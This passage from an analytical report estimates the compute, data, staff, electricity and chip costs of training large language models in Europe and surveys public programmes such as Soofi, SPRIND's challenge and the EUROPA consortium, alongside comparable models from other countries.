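- a more precise copy of the parameter, so that very small adjustments do not vanish in rounding (4 bytes)
- two running averages of past gradients and their squares, which steady the adjustments (8 bytes)

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, or 4.8 terabytes for the dense model. This would fill 27 B200s, not counting the intermediate results needed for the backward pass. Kolibri would need about 1.2 terabytes on the same basis. Arcee used a newer method called Muon, which keeps one running average instead of two for most parameters, saving about a quarter of this memory. Memory sets the minimum number of chips needed for training, but a developer who wants to finish within months needs many more.

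### Data

The dense model would be easier to supply with German text than Kolibri because it needs fewer tokens. If German made up 21.3% of its six trillion tokens, as in Kolibri's pre-training, it would need about 1.3 trillion German tokens, less than the 1.94 trillion in open datasets. Aleph Alpha had to find more German text because it trained a smaller model on over three times as much text overall. Hartel and Dürr also had another reason to build their own collection system, since the open datasets would not have given them a continuous supply of recent text.

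Critics thought Soofi S was trained on too many tokens for its size. It was trained on 27 trillion tokens, which is about 900 for each of its 30 billion parameters, or more than 8,000 for each active parameter. The recommended ratio is 20. Michael Fromm, one of the project's technical leaders, told The Decoder that the old rules for dense models do not simply carry over to mixtures of experts. The critics also overlook the usual reason for going far above 20, which is to save on running costs later.

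Text from the open web costs little to collect, but filtering it costs money, and generating text with a model takes computing time. Aleph Alpha rephrased German pages with Mistral-NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters. For a model that size, reading a trillion tokens and writing another trillion takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of what Kolibri's training took. Some text also requires a licence. The Soofi developers used commercially licensed sources, and *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* promises exact figures for those sources' share of the training mixture, though the texts will stay private. Using books without permission can cost far more than training. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books.

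### Trial runs

Before the final run, a developer has to choose the model's design, the mixture of data and the size of the training steps. Nobody can calculate the best choices, so developers test them on smaller models. Barlow writes in *Model Training as Code* that most of the daily work at Aleph Alpha consists of such experiments. The company's "model factory", Savanna, defines the whole training process in code. Anyone on the team can run a small version of the process in less than five minutes to see whether a change breaks anything. A larger test every night checks that training still improves the model.

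Savanna also saves computing by reusing results. If the team wants to try two sizes of training step for learning from example answers and two for reinforcement learning, there are four combinations to test. The system runs the first stage only twice, because each result is the starting point for two versions of the second. The savings grow quickly with more stages and settings.

Developers often also train complete smaller models first. Arcee built Trinity Nano, with 6 billion parameters, and Trinity Mini, with 26 billion, and trained each on 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, the two together took almost a fifth as much compute as Trinity Large. The preparation seems to have helped. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, none of the three runs had a "loss spike", a sudden jump in prediction error that can force a team to return to an earlier saved version and repeat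 work. *Kolibri and Europe’s Emerging Industrial AI Ecosystem* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) reports that Aleph Alpha also started with a smaller model, and said publicly that it had gone from this 30-billion-parameter precursor to Kolibri in about three months.

Even the large run involves some trial and error. During Aleph Alpha's most recent large pre-training run, which Barlow does not name, the team stopped and resumed training several times to change settings after seeing interim test results. On 768 chips at four dollars per chip per hour, each lost day costs about 74,000 dollars.

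Published accounts of spending suggest that the final training run is usually the smaller part of the computing bill. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about five billion dollars on computing for research and training the year before, and that only a minority went to the final training runs of released models. OpenAI explores many ideas that never reach a product, so a company that mostly follows published methods can spend proportionally less on research. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of 5.6 million dollars for V3 covers only the model's official training and, according to its technical report, excludes earlier research and experiments.

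Arcee is a closer comparison for a European startup. It put the total cost of a family of models built in about six months at 20 million dollars, including computing, salaries, data and storage. The main training run for Trinity Large took 1.6 million chip-hours, or about 6.5 million dollars at four dollars an hour. Even at a company with about 30 employees and a tight budget, that run made up only a third of the total cost.

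### Later training stages

After the main phase, Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri on another 3.6 trillion tokens of selected and very long texts, about 15% of the total. This takes roughly as much compute per token as the main phase. Reinforcement learning is harder to budget for, because the model has to generate its own practice answers one token at a time, and chips run far below their peak speed during generation.

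Aleph Alpha used more than 1.2 million tasks in this stage but does not appear to have published its cost. If the dense model attempted each of 1.2 million tasks 16 times and wrote 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would produce 192 billion tokens. Training on those tokens would take about 107,000 chip-hours with the chips at 40% of their peak speed. Writing them takes a third as much arithmetic, but would add about 355,000 chip-hours if the chips reached only 4% of peak. The total would be about 460,000 chip-hours, or $1.8 million, which is 14% of the cost of pre-training.

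DeepSeek said in 2025 that the later training of its V3.2 model had cost more than 10% as much as pre-training. Some developers spend far more. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed reinforcement learning taking about as much compute as pre-training.

Someone also has to write tasks for the later stages, with reliable ways to mark the answers. Aleph Alpha built tests for public administration, the car industry, semiconductors, industrial technology and aerospace without using customers' data, according to TestingCatalog. This work can improve a model in ways that extra parameters would not. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, Kolibri avoided a wrong answer on 44% of the questions, compared with 14.8% for the earlier Kolibri Origin. Kolibri was trained to decline when it lacks evidence, which probably explains much of the difference, though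 the two models also differ in other ways.

### Staff

Staff can cost more than the final training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that research staff accounted for 29 to 49% of development costs, counting their shares in the company, while energy accounted for 2 to 6%.

Pay at the leading American laboratories has risen sharply since then. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's pay in shares averaged about 1.5 million dollars per employee that year. At that rate, the 66 people credited with Kolibri's technical report would cost almost 100 million dollars a year, more than seven times the rent for the dense model's training run. At a more typical German rate of 150,000 euros each, including social contributions, they would cost about 10 million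 euros. European developers can therefore build models for much less than American developers can, as long as their best people do not leave for American salaries.

A large team also has to coordinate its work. Barlow writes that training has become too complicated for any one person to fully understand. Laboratories usually give each team one stage of the process, but a team can improve its own stage without improving the final model. Aleph Alpha has instead made some teams responsible for an ability from beginning to end. Its multilingual team, for instance, prepares the example answers, practice tasks and tests for German.

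Hoeijmakers argues that this accumulated skill is worth more than Kolibri itself, because any model soon becomes outdated, while a team that has built one can build another. If he is right, a buyer who lets the team break up loses much of what it paid for. He traces part of Aleph Alpha's experience to OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded German research project. Aleph Alpha says it went from the precursor to Kolibri in three months, which supports his view, but that figure leaves out the years of work on Luminous and Pharia.

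### Serving users

Once the model is trained, each token it reads or writes takes about two operations per active parameter, a third of the compute a token takes in training. Processing 18 trillion tokens for users would therefore take the dense model as much compute as its pre-training did. A million people using 10,000 tokens a day would reach that total in five years, and ten million people in six months. Models that reason at length before they answer can use 10,000 tokens on a single difficult question.

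The time it takes to read memory often limits a model's speed more than arithmetic does. To write one token, the chips have to read every active parameter from memory, which takes longer than the multiplication. Operators therefore process many users' requests together, so that the chips read the parameters once for all of them. This works less well for a mixture of experts with few users, because their tokens are spread across different experts. Kolibri sends each token to six of its 384 experts, so it has to process 64 tokens together for each expert to receive one on average.

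Long documents also take up memory. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters stores about half a megabyte for every token of text it is processing, so one user's 100,000-token text takes up about 50 gigabytes. Kolibri and Soofi S limit this storage to a few of their layers. Soofi reports that Soofi S generates eight to nine times as much text per chip as dense models of 14 to 24 billion parameters, with 32 requests at a time and texts of 40,000 tokens.

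An operator that keeps a model available at all hours has to pay for chips even when nobody is using them. At four dollars an hour, a single B200 for Kolibri costs about 35,000 dollars a year. The dense model would more likely run on a standard server with eight B200s, which costs about 280,000 dollars a year. A national service would need many such servers, and within a few years they could easily cost more than the training.

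### Electricity and grid connections in Germany

A B200 uses about 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and cooling adds perhaps another fifth. The dense model's training run would therefore use about 7.2 million kilowatt-hours. Medium-sized industrial customers in Germany paid around 18 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, roughly twice as much as American ones. At that price, electricity for the run would cost 1.3 million euros, which the rent for the chips normally includes. Halving the price would save only about 5% of the rent, so German power prices are not a serious obstacle to training a model of this size.

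Electricity prices matter more for the data centres that serve millions of users. The Schwarz Group's planned site for 100,000 chips would, if full, draw more than 200 megawatts and use almost two billion kilowatt-hours a year. Each one-cent increase in the price of a kilowatt-hour would add about 19 million euros to its annual costs. Operators can move some of the work to countries with cheaper power. Aleph Alpha trained Kolibri partly in Finland, which has some of the cheapest electricity in Europe, though the company may have had other reasons for choosing it.

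Getting connected to the grid is often harder than paying for the electricity. German network operators can charge large new customers a one-off fee for each kilowatt of capacity they reserve. The rate depends on the region and the voltage, but at 100 euros per kilowatt, the fee for a 200-megawatt data centre would be 20 million euros. The Schwarz Group is spending 11 billion euros on its site, so a fee of that size would hardly affect its decision to build. The wait is a bigger problem. The energy think tank Ember found in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's established hubs, including Frankfurt, wait seven to ten years on average for a connection. A developer that needs only 768 chips can rent space in an existing data centre, but one that needs tens of thousands has to build where the grid has spare capacity.

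### American chips and American budgets

Aleph Alpha and the Soofi consortium both trained on chips designed by Nvidia in California. Soofi still calls its model "sovereign end to end", because training took place in Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich under European rules. The main alternatives for training at this scale come from AMD and Google, which are also American, and from Huawei in China. European companies design processors for supercomputers and chips for running small models, but none sells a comparable chip for training large ones.

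Companies outside the United States control parts of the supply chain. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, mostly with memory from South Korea, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing them. ASML's position gives Europe some bargaining power, but turning that into a European training chip would take years. A new chip would also need software, because most developers have written their training code for Nvidia's chips.

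The United States has shown that it may restrict chip sales even to allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including Poland and several other EU members. Germany was among the 18 partners exempt from the caps. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before most of it took effect. Under a ban, German data centres could keep using the chips they already have, and 768 of them are enough to train a model like Kolibri. But developers could not expand or replace worn-out machines, and they would fall further behind with each new generation of chips.

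Even without restrictions, European developers compete for chips with much richer buyers. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced a one-billion-euro data centre in Munich with up to 10,000 chips. That is about 100,000 euros per chip, including the rest of the data centre. At that price, installing 768 chips would cost 77 million euros, most of the 110 million that Aleph Alpha received for its shares in the 2023 round. Renting them for half a year is much cheaper, but the developer then depends on someone else to buy them.

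Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about 220 billion dollars of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to 205 billion, Microsoft about 170 billion and Meta up to 145 billion. The total is up to 740 billion dollars, or about two billion a day. The 500 million euros that the Schwarz Group committed to the merger of Aleph Alpha and Cohere would cover less than a day of that spending. The EU's planned AI "gigafactories" are much larger than anything Aleph Alpha has used, but their total cost is in the tens of billions, compared with hundreds of billions for the four American companies.

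The American figures include warehouses, ordinary cloud services and computers that the companies rent to others, so they overstate what goes into developing models. Much of the AI spending goes to serving customers. A European company could train one model with 300 billion parameters on a smaller budget, but it would need far more money than it has today to run thousands of experiments at once, train a new model every few months and offer each one to hundreds of millions of people.

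## Public programmes in Germany and the European Union

European governments support the training of AI models mainly with grants and free use of public supercomputers. Germany has given about 20 million euros to the research consortium Soofi and set aside 125 million for a competition to find new methods. The European Union mostly gives computing time. In June 2026 it chose EUROPA, an Italian-led consortium, to train a model with more than 400 billion parameters.

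### Soofi

Soofi, short for Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models, follows OpenGPT-X, a German research project that produced the 7-billion-parameter model Teuken-7B. Fraunhofer institutes, universities and two start-ups do the research for Soofi, and the German AI Association, an industry body, coordinates it. The federal economics ministry funded Soofi with 20 million euros until July 2026, according to heise online's *Soofi*. The consortium aimed to build an open model with 100 billion parameters and a version that reasons before it answers.

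Leibniz University Hannover ordered the computing power from Deutsche Telekom, which agreed to run about 130 Nvidia servers, with more than 1,000 B200 chips, exclusively for Soofi from March 2026 (Deutsche Telekom, 2025). The company put the contract's value in the tens of millions, so the ministry's 20 million euros can hardly have covered both the chips and the researchers.

So far the consortium has presented only Soofi S, which has about 32 billion parameters, a third of the planned size. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* reports that training took 253,000 chip-hours, which would cost about a million dollars at four dollars per chip-hour. This total implies that the chips ran at about 25% of their peak speed, rather than the 10% estimated above from the dates of the run.

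The thousand reserved chips could do that much work in ten days, and they could have trained a larger model. A mixture of experts with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, would take about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 27 trillion tokens. At Soofi's efficiency, the reserved chips could do that in about a month. Time was probably the tighter limit, because the chips became available in March and the funding was due to end in July.

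To save time, the team copied the design of Nvidia's open-weight model Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged. According to Fraunhofer IIS's *Soofi*, this decision made it possible to train a strong model in a few months. Existing software could also run the new model immediately. Nvidia's public datasets also supplied about four-fifths of the text for the first and longest phase of training.

The consortium itself contributed mainly the German data. German made up 7.2% of the text in the first phase and 15.3% in the second, compared with about 5% for all non-English languages combined in Nvidia's recipe. Good German web pages were so scarce that the team used one collection more than eight times. It also added machine translations of English text and 193 million articles licensed from German newspapers and trade journals.

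Soofi S and Nemotron have the same design, so comparing them shows fairly directly what the change of data achieved. The scores below are percentages from the consortium's own tests of the base models, before the later training stages.

| Model | English average | German average | German language proficiency | LBPP (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 77.3 | 85.3 | 88.8 | 31.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 76.7 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 38.1 |
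| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B (Alibaba) | 81.3 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 79.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 22.4 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 71.1 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 6.4 |

Soofi S is much better at German than Nemotron and no worse at English on average, which is a good result for a million dollars of computing. It also beats Apertus, a dense model with more than twice as many parameters. But Qwen3.5, which has about the same number of active parameters as Soofi S, does better in both languages, so a company that cares only about quality has little reason to prefer Soofi S. There is more reason to choose it if a company has to know what went into its model, because outsiders can rebuild about 99% of Soofi's data mixture, while Alibaba does not publish the mixture for Qwen3.5.

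Outsiders soon found a mistake in the open data. The team had included practice questions rephrased from the training sections of 25 standard tests. Some came from the actual GPQA science test, because GPQA is a single set of questions labelled "train" and the team's software relied on the label. The model's score on GPQA Diamond had risen from 32.3 to 43.4 during the second phase of training, and the team had noticed nothing unusual. According to The Decoder, the original report had given Soofi S a 9.6-point lead over Nemotron on that test. The team withdrew the GPQA results and recalculated the averages for all models, which did not change the ranking. A developer with private data could make the same mistake without anyone outside finding out.

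The programming scores also warrant caution. Soofi S narrowly beats Nemotron on HumanEval, a test whose questions have been public since 2021, but loses by seven points on LBPP, which was designed to avoid questions that models might already have seen.

Soofi S was still in testing with companies in the summer of 2026. Fraunhofer IIS gave September as the planned release date, and Ermisch (2026), in *AI made in Germany*, reported on 7 September that the consortium was preparing the release. The Decoder wrote in July that the consortium was already training a larger model, Soofi L, but Ermisch described larger models as a future possibility if the project continues. Neither a general release of Soofi S nor a larger model appears to have followed by early December. Bienert, who coordinates the project, sees the model as proof that Germany has the talent to compete. Keeping that talent together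 requires funding beyond the first model, which the original grant did not provide.

### SPRIND's search for a new method

SPRIND, the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, wants its 125-million-euro Next Frontier AI Challenge to fund new approaches rather than another model like Soofi S. The challenge is open to teams from across Europe, including Britain and Switzerland. Applicants had to show how they might improve at least one important measure, such as energy consumption or data requirements, by a factor of ten.

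SPRIND's *THE VISION* (2026) excludes incremental improvements to existing architectures. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* gives examples of excluded work, including copies of Llama or Qwen, more efficient routing between experts, and projects that rely mainly on greater scale. Kolibri and Soofi S would not have qualified under these criteria.

A jury picked ten teams in July 2026 from applicants in more than 30 countries, as SPRIND (2026) announced. Three are from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy. The jury will drop teams along the way:

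| Stage | Length | Teams | Money per team | What a team has to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 10 | up to €3 million | first evidence that its idea works |
| 2 | 8 months | up to 6 | up to €8 million | reliable engineering and proof that the method improves with scale |
| 3 | 9 months | up to 3 | up to €15.5 million | a working prototype, applications in testing and documents for investors |

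Three million euros is enough for a serious experiment. Ten people at 150,000 euros a year would cost about 0.9 million over seven months. The rest would pay for at least half a million B200 chip-hours at four dollars an hour, more than the main phase of Kolibri's training took. A method that needs only a tenth of the data or energy should show its advantage well below that scale.

Most of the teams do not seem to be building language models. SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026) describes work on robots, industrial hardware, scientific discovery, and systems that read live measurements from machines. Some teams want models that keep learning while people use them, which today's language models do not do. One approach aims to make language models much more efficient by training a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text. Even if the challenge succeeds,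 it may not give Germany a large language model.

A team that wins every stage receives 26.5 million euros over two years, far too little to compete with the leading laboratories. SPRIND therefore wants each of the three winners to raise about a billion euros when the challenge ends in autumn 2028. It will help them look for investors, but its own budget does not include this money.

Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the challenge, points out that European AI companies have already raised such sums. AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London each raised more than a billion dollars in early funding, and Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, raised 650 million. These rounds show that investors will pay for untested methods in Europe. But Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, founded AMI Labs, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo project, founded Ineffable. Most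 university spin-outs have no one that famous, so they will have to persuade investors with results.

SPRIND provides funding without taking shares, so the founders keep control, but the state has no shares it could use to block a sale. This matters because American companies have bought several of Europe's best AI laboratories, including DeepMind and Finland's Silo AI.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge and EUROPA

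Developers can apply to the EU for time on a particular supercomputer. For example, EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models* records an award of 600,000 node-hours over three months on Italy's Leonardo for a 27-billion-parameter model. Each Leonardo node has four chips, so the award is 2.4 million chip-hours.

The EU has also run contests, including the Large AI Grand Challenge, which required models with at least 30 billion parameters, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service. It drew 94 proposals, and four start-ups shared a million euros and eight million chip-hours, according to LUMI, a supercomputer centre in Finland. One winner, the Latvian company Tilde, released a 30-billion-parameter model in 2025.

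In February 2026 the European Commission launched a much more ambitious contest, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which called for a model with at least 400 billion parameters and would have only one winner. Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026) sets out the conditions. The lead applicant had to be a company under EU control that had already developed models with more than 100 billion parameters and had expertise in all the official EU languages. The winner has to publish the model's weights and architecture and comply with the EU AI Act. Few European companies could have led a bid. Aleph Alpha, for instance, had never released a model with more than 70 billion parameters.

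The prize is up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of public supercomputers, for one year. In return, the European Commission asks for a model "designed to outperform state-of-the-art systems" on a range of tasks (*Turning strategy into action*, 2026). Outperforming those systems is far harder than reaching 400 billion parameters, because a developer can raise the parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model simply by adding experts. The Commission appeared to treat size as a sign of ability when it announced the winner on 19 June, calling 400 billion parameters "a scale associated with the world's most advanced AI systems" (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

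EUROPA consists of Domyn, a Milan company that sells AI to banks, governments and heavy industry, and two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IIS. Both institutes also work on Soofi, so EUROPA can draw on recent experience of a large training run. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised in June to train the model from scratch, publish everything needed to reproduce it and release it within a year (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*).

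Domyn's earlier models include Domyn-Large, with 263 billion parameters, and Colosseum, with 355 billion, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Domyn says Colosseum was first trained on 11 trillion tokens in Nvidia's cloud, and that the company then trained it on another two trillion. If Colosseum is a dense model, both stages together took about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice as much as the 300-billion-parameter model in the cost estimates above. Training a model on public European computers from the beginning will differ from this earlier work.

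Domyn's backers include G42 of Abu Dhabi and the American bank BNY, and the company declined to tell Reuters how it was funding the project. Since the contest required EU control, the Commission must have concluded that foreign investors do not control Domyn.

### What the share of EuroHPC is worth

EuroHPC JU, the public body that runs the European supercomputer network, does not seem to publish a single figure for its AI computing capacity, so the estimate here adds up its main machines. It has bought 12 supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, 2026), but four provide most of the AI capacity already in use. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, and MareNostrum 5 in Spain has about 4,500 H100s. Leonardo has about 13,800 of the older A100s, and LUMI has about 11,900 AMD chips. Together the four can perform roughly 3.7 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision.

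A 2.5% share is about 9.3 × 10^17 operations per second, equivalent to 410 B200s. If those chips ran at peak speed all year, they would do 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Real training runs achieve only part of this, and the table shows what fraction various models would need. The 500-billion-parameter model, with 25 billion active parameters and 25 trillion training tokens, is a guess at what EUROPA might build.

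| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of peak needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large (400 billion parameters, 13 billion active) | 1.3 × 10^24 | 5% |
| Possible EUROPA model (500 billion, 25 billion active) | 3.8 × 10^24 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion, 49 billion active) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Dense model (400 billion, 20 tokens per parameter) | 1.9 × 10^25 | 66% |

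The prize provides easily enough computing time to train a 400-billion-parameter mixture of experts like Arcee's Trinity Large, and it should be enough for the possible EUROPA model. At the 13% of peak that Kolibri reached, the main run would use the whole year's computing time. At Soofi's 25%, almost half would be left for trial runs and later training stages. The prize is not enough to train a dense model of the required size.

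Matching DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was a few months behind the best models at release, would take excellent engineering and leave almost nothing for experiments. The prize therefore pays for a model of the required size, but probably not for one that outperforms the state of the art in 2027.

The estimate could be off by a factor of two or more. EuroHPC controls only part of the time on many of its machines, and if the 2.5% applies to that part alone, the prize may be worth half as much. New machines such as Alice Recoque in France could make it worth more. The consortium also has to get enough chips at the same time, and code written for Nvidia's chips needs changes before it runs well on LUMI.

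Renting the same computing power on B200s would cost about 14 million dollars at four dollars per chip-hour. That's a small sum given the expectations for EUROPA, though Domyn (2026) calls the award one of the largest of its kind in the EU's history. Domyn is also building a supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates. Domyn doesn't appear to have announced how much of it EUROPA will use, but a few thousand modern chips would multiply the project's computing power.

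Sharka argues that Europe already has enough computing power to train a leading model, because training needs far less than serving hundreds of millions of people. His argument is consistent with the figures for a model of EUROPA's size. Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) concedes that serving the model would take huge new infrastructure, and proposes to spread the work over data centres in all 27 member states. The prize does not cover any of the infrastructure for serving the model.

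### EUROPA's progress

By late October 2026, the consortium was planning to release a model with about 500 billion parameters in 2027, according to *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026). On 20 October, Domyn released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model that it trained on 13 trillion tokens using Leonardo. By the usual rule, the training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of what the possible EUROPA model would need. Domyn Edge shows that the company can complete a long training run on a EuroHPC machine, but a small model avoids most of the difficulty of spreading hundreds of billions of parameters over many chips.

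EUROPA does not appear to have announced the start of its main training run by early December. Sharka promised a release in the first half of 2027, which would leave little time for a run lasting several months and the training that follows it.

Finding enough data may be another problem. The model has to cover all 24 official EU languages, and some, such as Maltese and Irish, have very little text online. Sharka hopes to get more text from public institutions and said in June that he expected the first agreements with governments within weeks. The consortium does not seem to have published any since. Without new text, it can translate English material, as Soofi did for German, but translations will not teach the model much about life in Malta.

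### OpenEuroLLM and the gigafactories

The EU also funds OpenEuroLLM, in which universities, companies and computing centres are developing open models for 35 languages. OpenEuroLLM's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe* presents Prelude, a 9-billion-parameter model, and describes a training run with 32 billion parameters. The project works at a much smaller scale than EUROPA, but its results can help other developers. Soofi S, for example, was trained partly on German translations produced by MultiSynt, a related project.

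The EU has set up 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries to offer start-ups access to supercomputers and free advice. EuroHPC JU puts the investment at 2.6 billion euros. The planned gigafactories would be far larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In 2026, EuroHPC received the legal power to support them, and it has briefed potential bidders. In November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven gigafactories, at a cost of about 30 billion euros, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*.

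A gigafactory with 100,000 B200s could do a year of EUROPA's computing in a day and a half. That would let a European developer run many experiments at full size instead of relying on one attempt. But the gigafactories will come too late for EUROPA's first model, and the EU will still have to decide how much of their capacity goes to training European models and how much to paying customers.

### Known methods or a new one

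EUROPA will probably produce a usable model, even if it is late or disappointing, because its method already works and the computing for a model of its size costs millions of dollars rather than billions. DeepSeek, Nvidia and Arcee have published much of what a developer needs to know, and Soofi showed that a new team can use such information to train a competitive small model in a few months. European authorities could keep running EUROPA's model if a foreign supplier cut them off, as happened in June 2026, when companies outside the United States suddenly lost access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

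Anyone can already download American and Chinese models of the same size, and there will be better ones by 2027, so EUROPA will need a clear advantage to find users. Its best chance is probably in the smaller European languages, where good data matters more than having 500 billion parameters.

Jano Costard, who heads SPRIND's challenges, argues that copying what the leading laboratories did five years ago would leave Europe five years behind. SPRIND's case is that European laboratories have less money than American ones and will lose if they do the same things. But when the basic method changes, early experience may matter more than capital, and a small laboratory can get ahead.

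The history of today's language models supports only part of this argument. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind almost all of them, in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google in chatbots. A small company could benefit from a new method, but the inventors did not keep their lead. If a SPRIND team discovers something as important, OpenAI and Google will have far more chips to exploit it. SPRIND wants its teams to develop technical secrets by the second stage, but these are hard to keep because rivals can hire the people who know them.

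DeepSeek came close to the leading laboratories largely by refining known methods. It made mixtures of experts more efficient and reduced the computation needed to handle long texts, but SPRIND's rules seem to exclude this kind of work. EUROPA could do it, but one year of computing time leaves little room for it. The Soofi partners are researching their own architectures, though on a much smaller budget. A public programme that paid one good team to improve its models for five years might do more to close the gap with the leading laboratories than a single large training run or a search for a breakthrough.

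## Large models built in other countries

Mistral AI of Paris has already built a model more than twice as large as the one the EU wants from EUROPA. Developers in at least eight other countries have built models of around 100 billion parameters or more. The table lists some of the main ones, with release dates. "Undisclosed" means the developer does not appear to have published the figure. The compute estimates assume six operations per active parameter per token, except Mistral's, which is based on the chips it used and its training time.

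| Developer | Model and date | Total / active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Weights | From scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | Large 4, October 2026 | 1.05 trillion / 49 billion | undisclosed | 0.6 to 1.6 × 10^25 | open | yes |
| Cohere (Canada) | Command A+, May 2026 | 218 billion / 25 billion | undisclosed | no estimate | open | yes |
| SK Telecom (South Korea) | A.X K1, December 2025 | 519 billion / 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | open | yes |
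| LG AI Research (South Korea) | K-EXAONE, December 2025 | 236 billion / 23 billion | 11 trillion | 1.5 × 10^24 | open | yes |
| Upstage (South Korea) | Solar Open, December 2025 | 102 billion / 12 billion | 20 trillion | 1.4 × 10^24 | open | yes |
| Rakuten (Japan) | Rakuten AI 3.0, March 2026 | about 700 billion / about 40 billion | undisclosed | no estimate | open | no |
| National Institute of Informatics (Japan) | LLM-jp-3, December 2024 | 172 billion, dense | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | open | yes |
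| Sarvam AI (India) | Sarvam-105B, February 2026 | 105 billion / 10.3 billion | 12 trillion | 7.4 × 10^23 | open | yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Falcon 180B, September 2023 | 180 billion, dense | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | open | yes |
| Sber (Russia) | GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, November 2025 | 702 billion / 36 billion | no firm figure | no estimate | open | yes |
| AI21 Labs (Israel) | Jamba Large 1.7, July 2025 | 398 billion / 94 billion | undisclosed | no estimate | open | yes |
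| EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS (Switzerland) | Apertus, September 2025 | 70 billion, dense | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | open | yes |

Apertus has fewer than 100 billion parameters, but training it took about three times as much compute as training A.X K1, which has seven times as many parameters. The three Korean models took similar amounts of compute to train, although the largest has five times as many parameters as the smallest.

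Every model in the table has open weights, partly because developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts. Naver, the Korean internet company, sells closed models that may be as large. Domyn's Colosseum, which has 355 billion parameters, is also closed.

### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in 2023. Its largest model, Mistral Large 4, is nicknamed "Le Chonk", after internet slang for a very fat cat. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) traces the name to a joke that spread online in June, when people posted invented test results for a giant Mistral model called "Le Chaton Fat". Some versions gave it more than 30 trillion parameters.

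The real Mistral Large 4 reads text and images and writes text. Mistral gives its size as 1.05 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active, and lists a 1.6-billion-parameter component for reading images. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 52 billion active parameters, as does Aleinikov. Counting the image component would account for only 1.6 billion of the 3 billion difference.

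Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, using text in more than 160 languages. Franzen puts the training time at roughly two months, which makes about 5.5 million chip-hours, or 22 million dollars at four dollars per chip-hour. That computing time is about one and a half times what EUROPA's prize provides for a whole year.

If the chips ran at 13% of their peak speed, as in Kolibri's main phase, they did about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. At the 35% that Meta reached with Llama 3.1, they did about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This range corresponds to 20 to 53 trillion training tokens. It also includes 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, so outsiders can't tell from these figures whether the model exceeds it.

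The previous model, Large 3, came out in December 2025 and had 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active. Mistral deprecated it less than 11 months later, on 31 October 2026, and advises customers to use Large 4 for new projects (Mistral, 2025). According to Franzen, Lample's science team has grown from three researchers to about 300 since the company was founded. If each researcher cost 150,000 euros a year, the team would cost 45 million euros a year, about twice the rent for the chips used to train Large 4.

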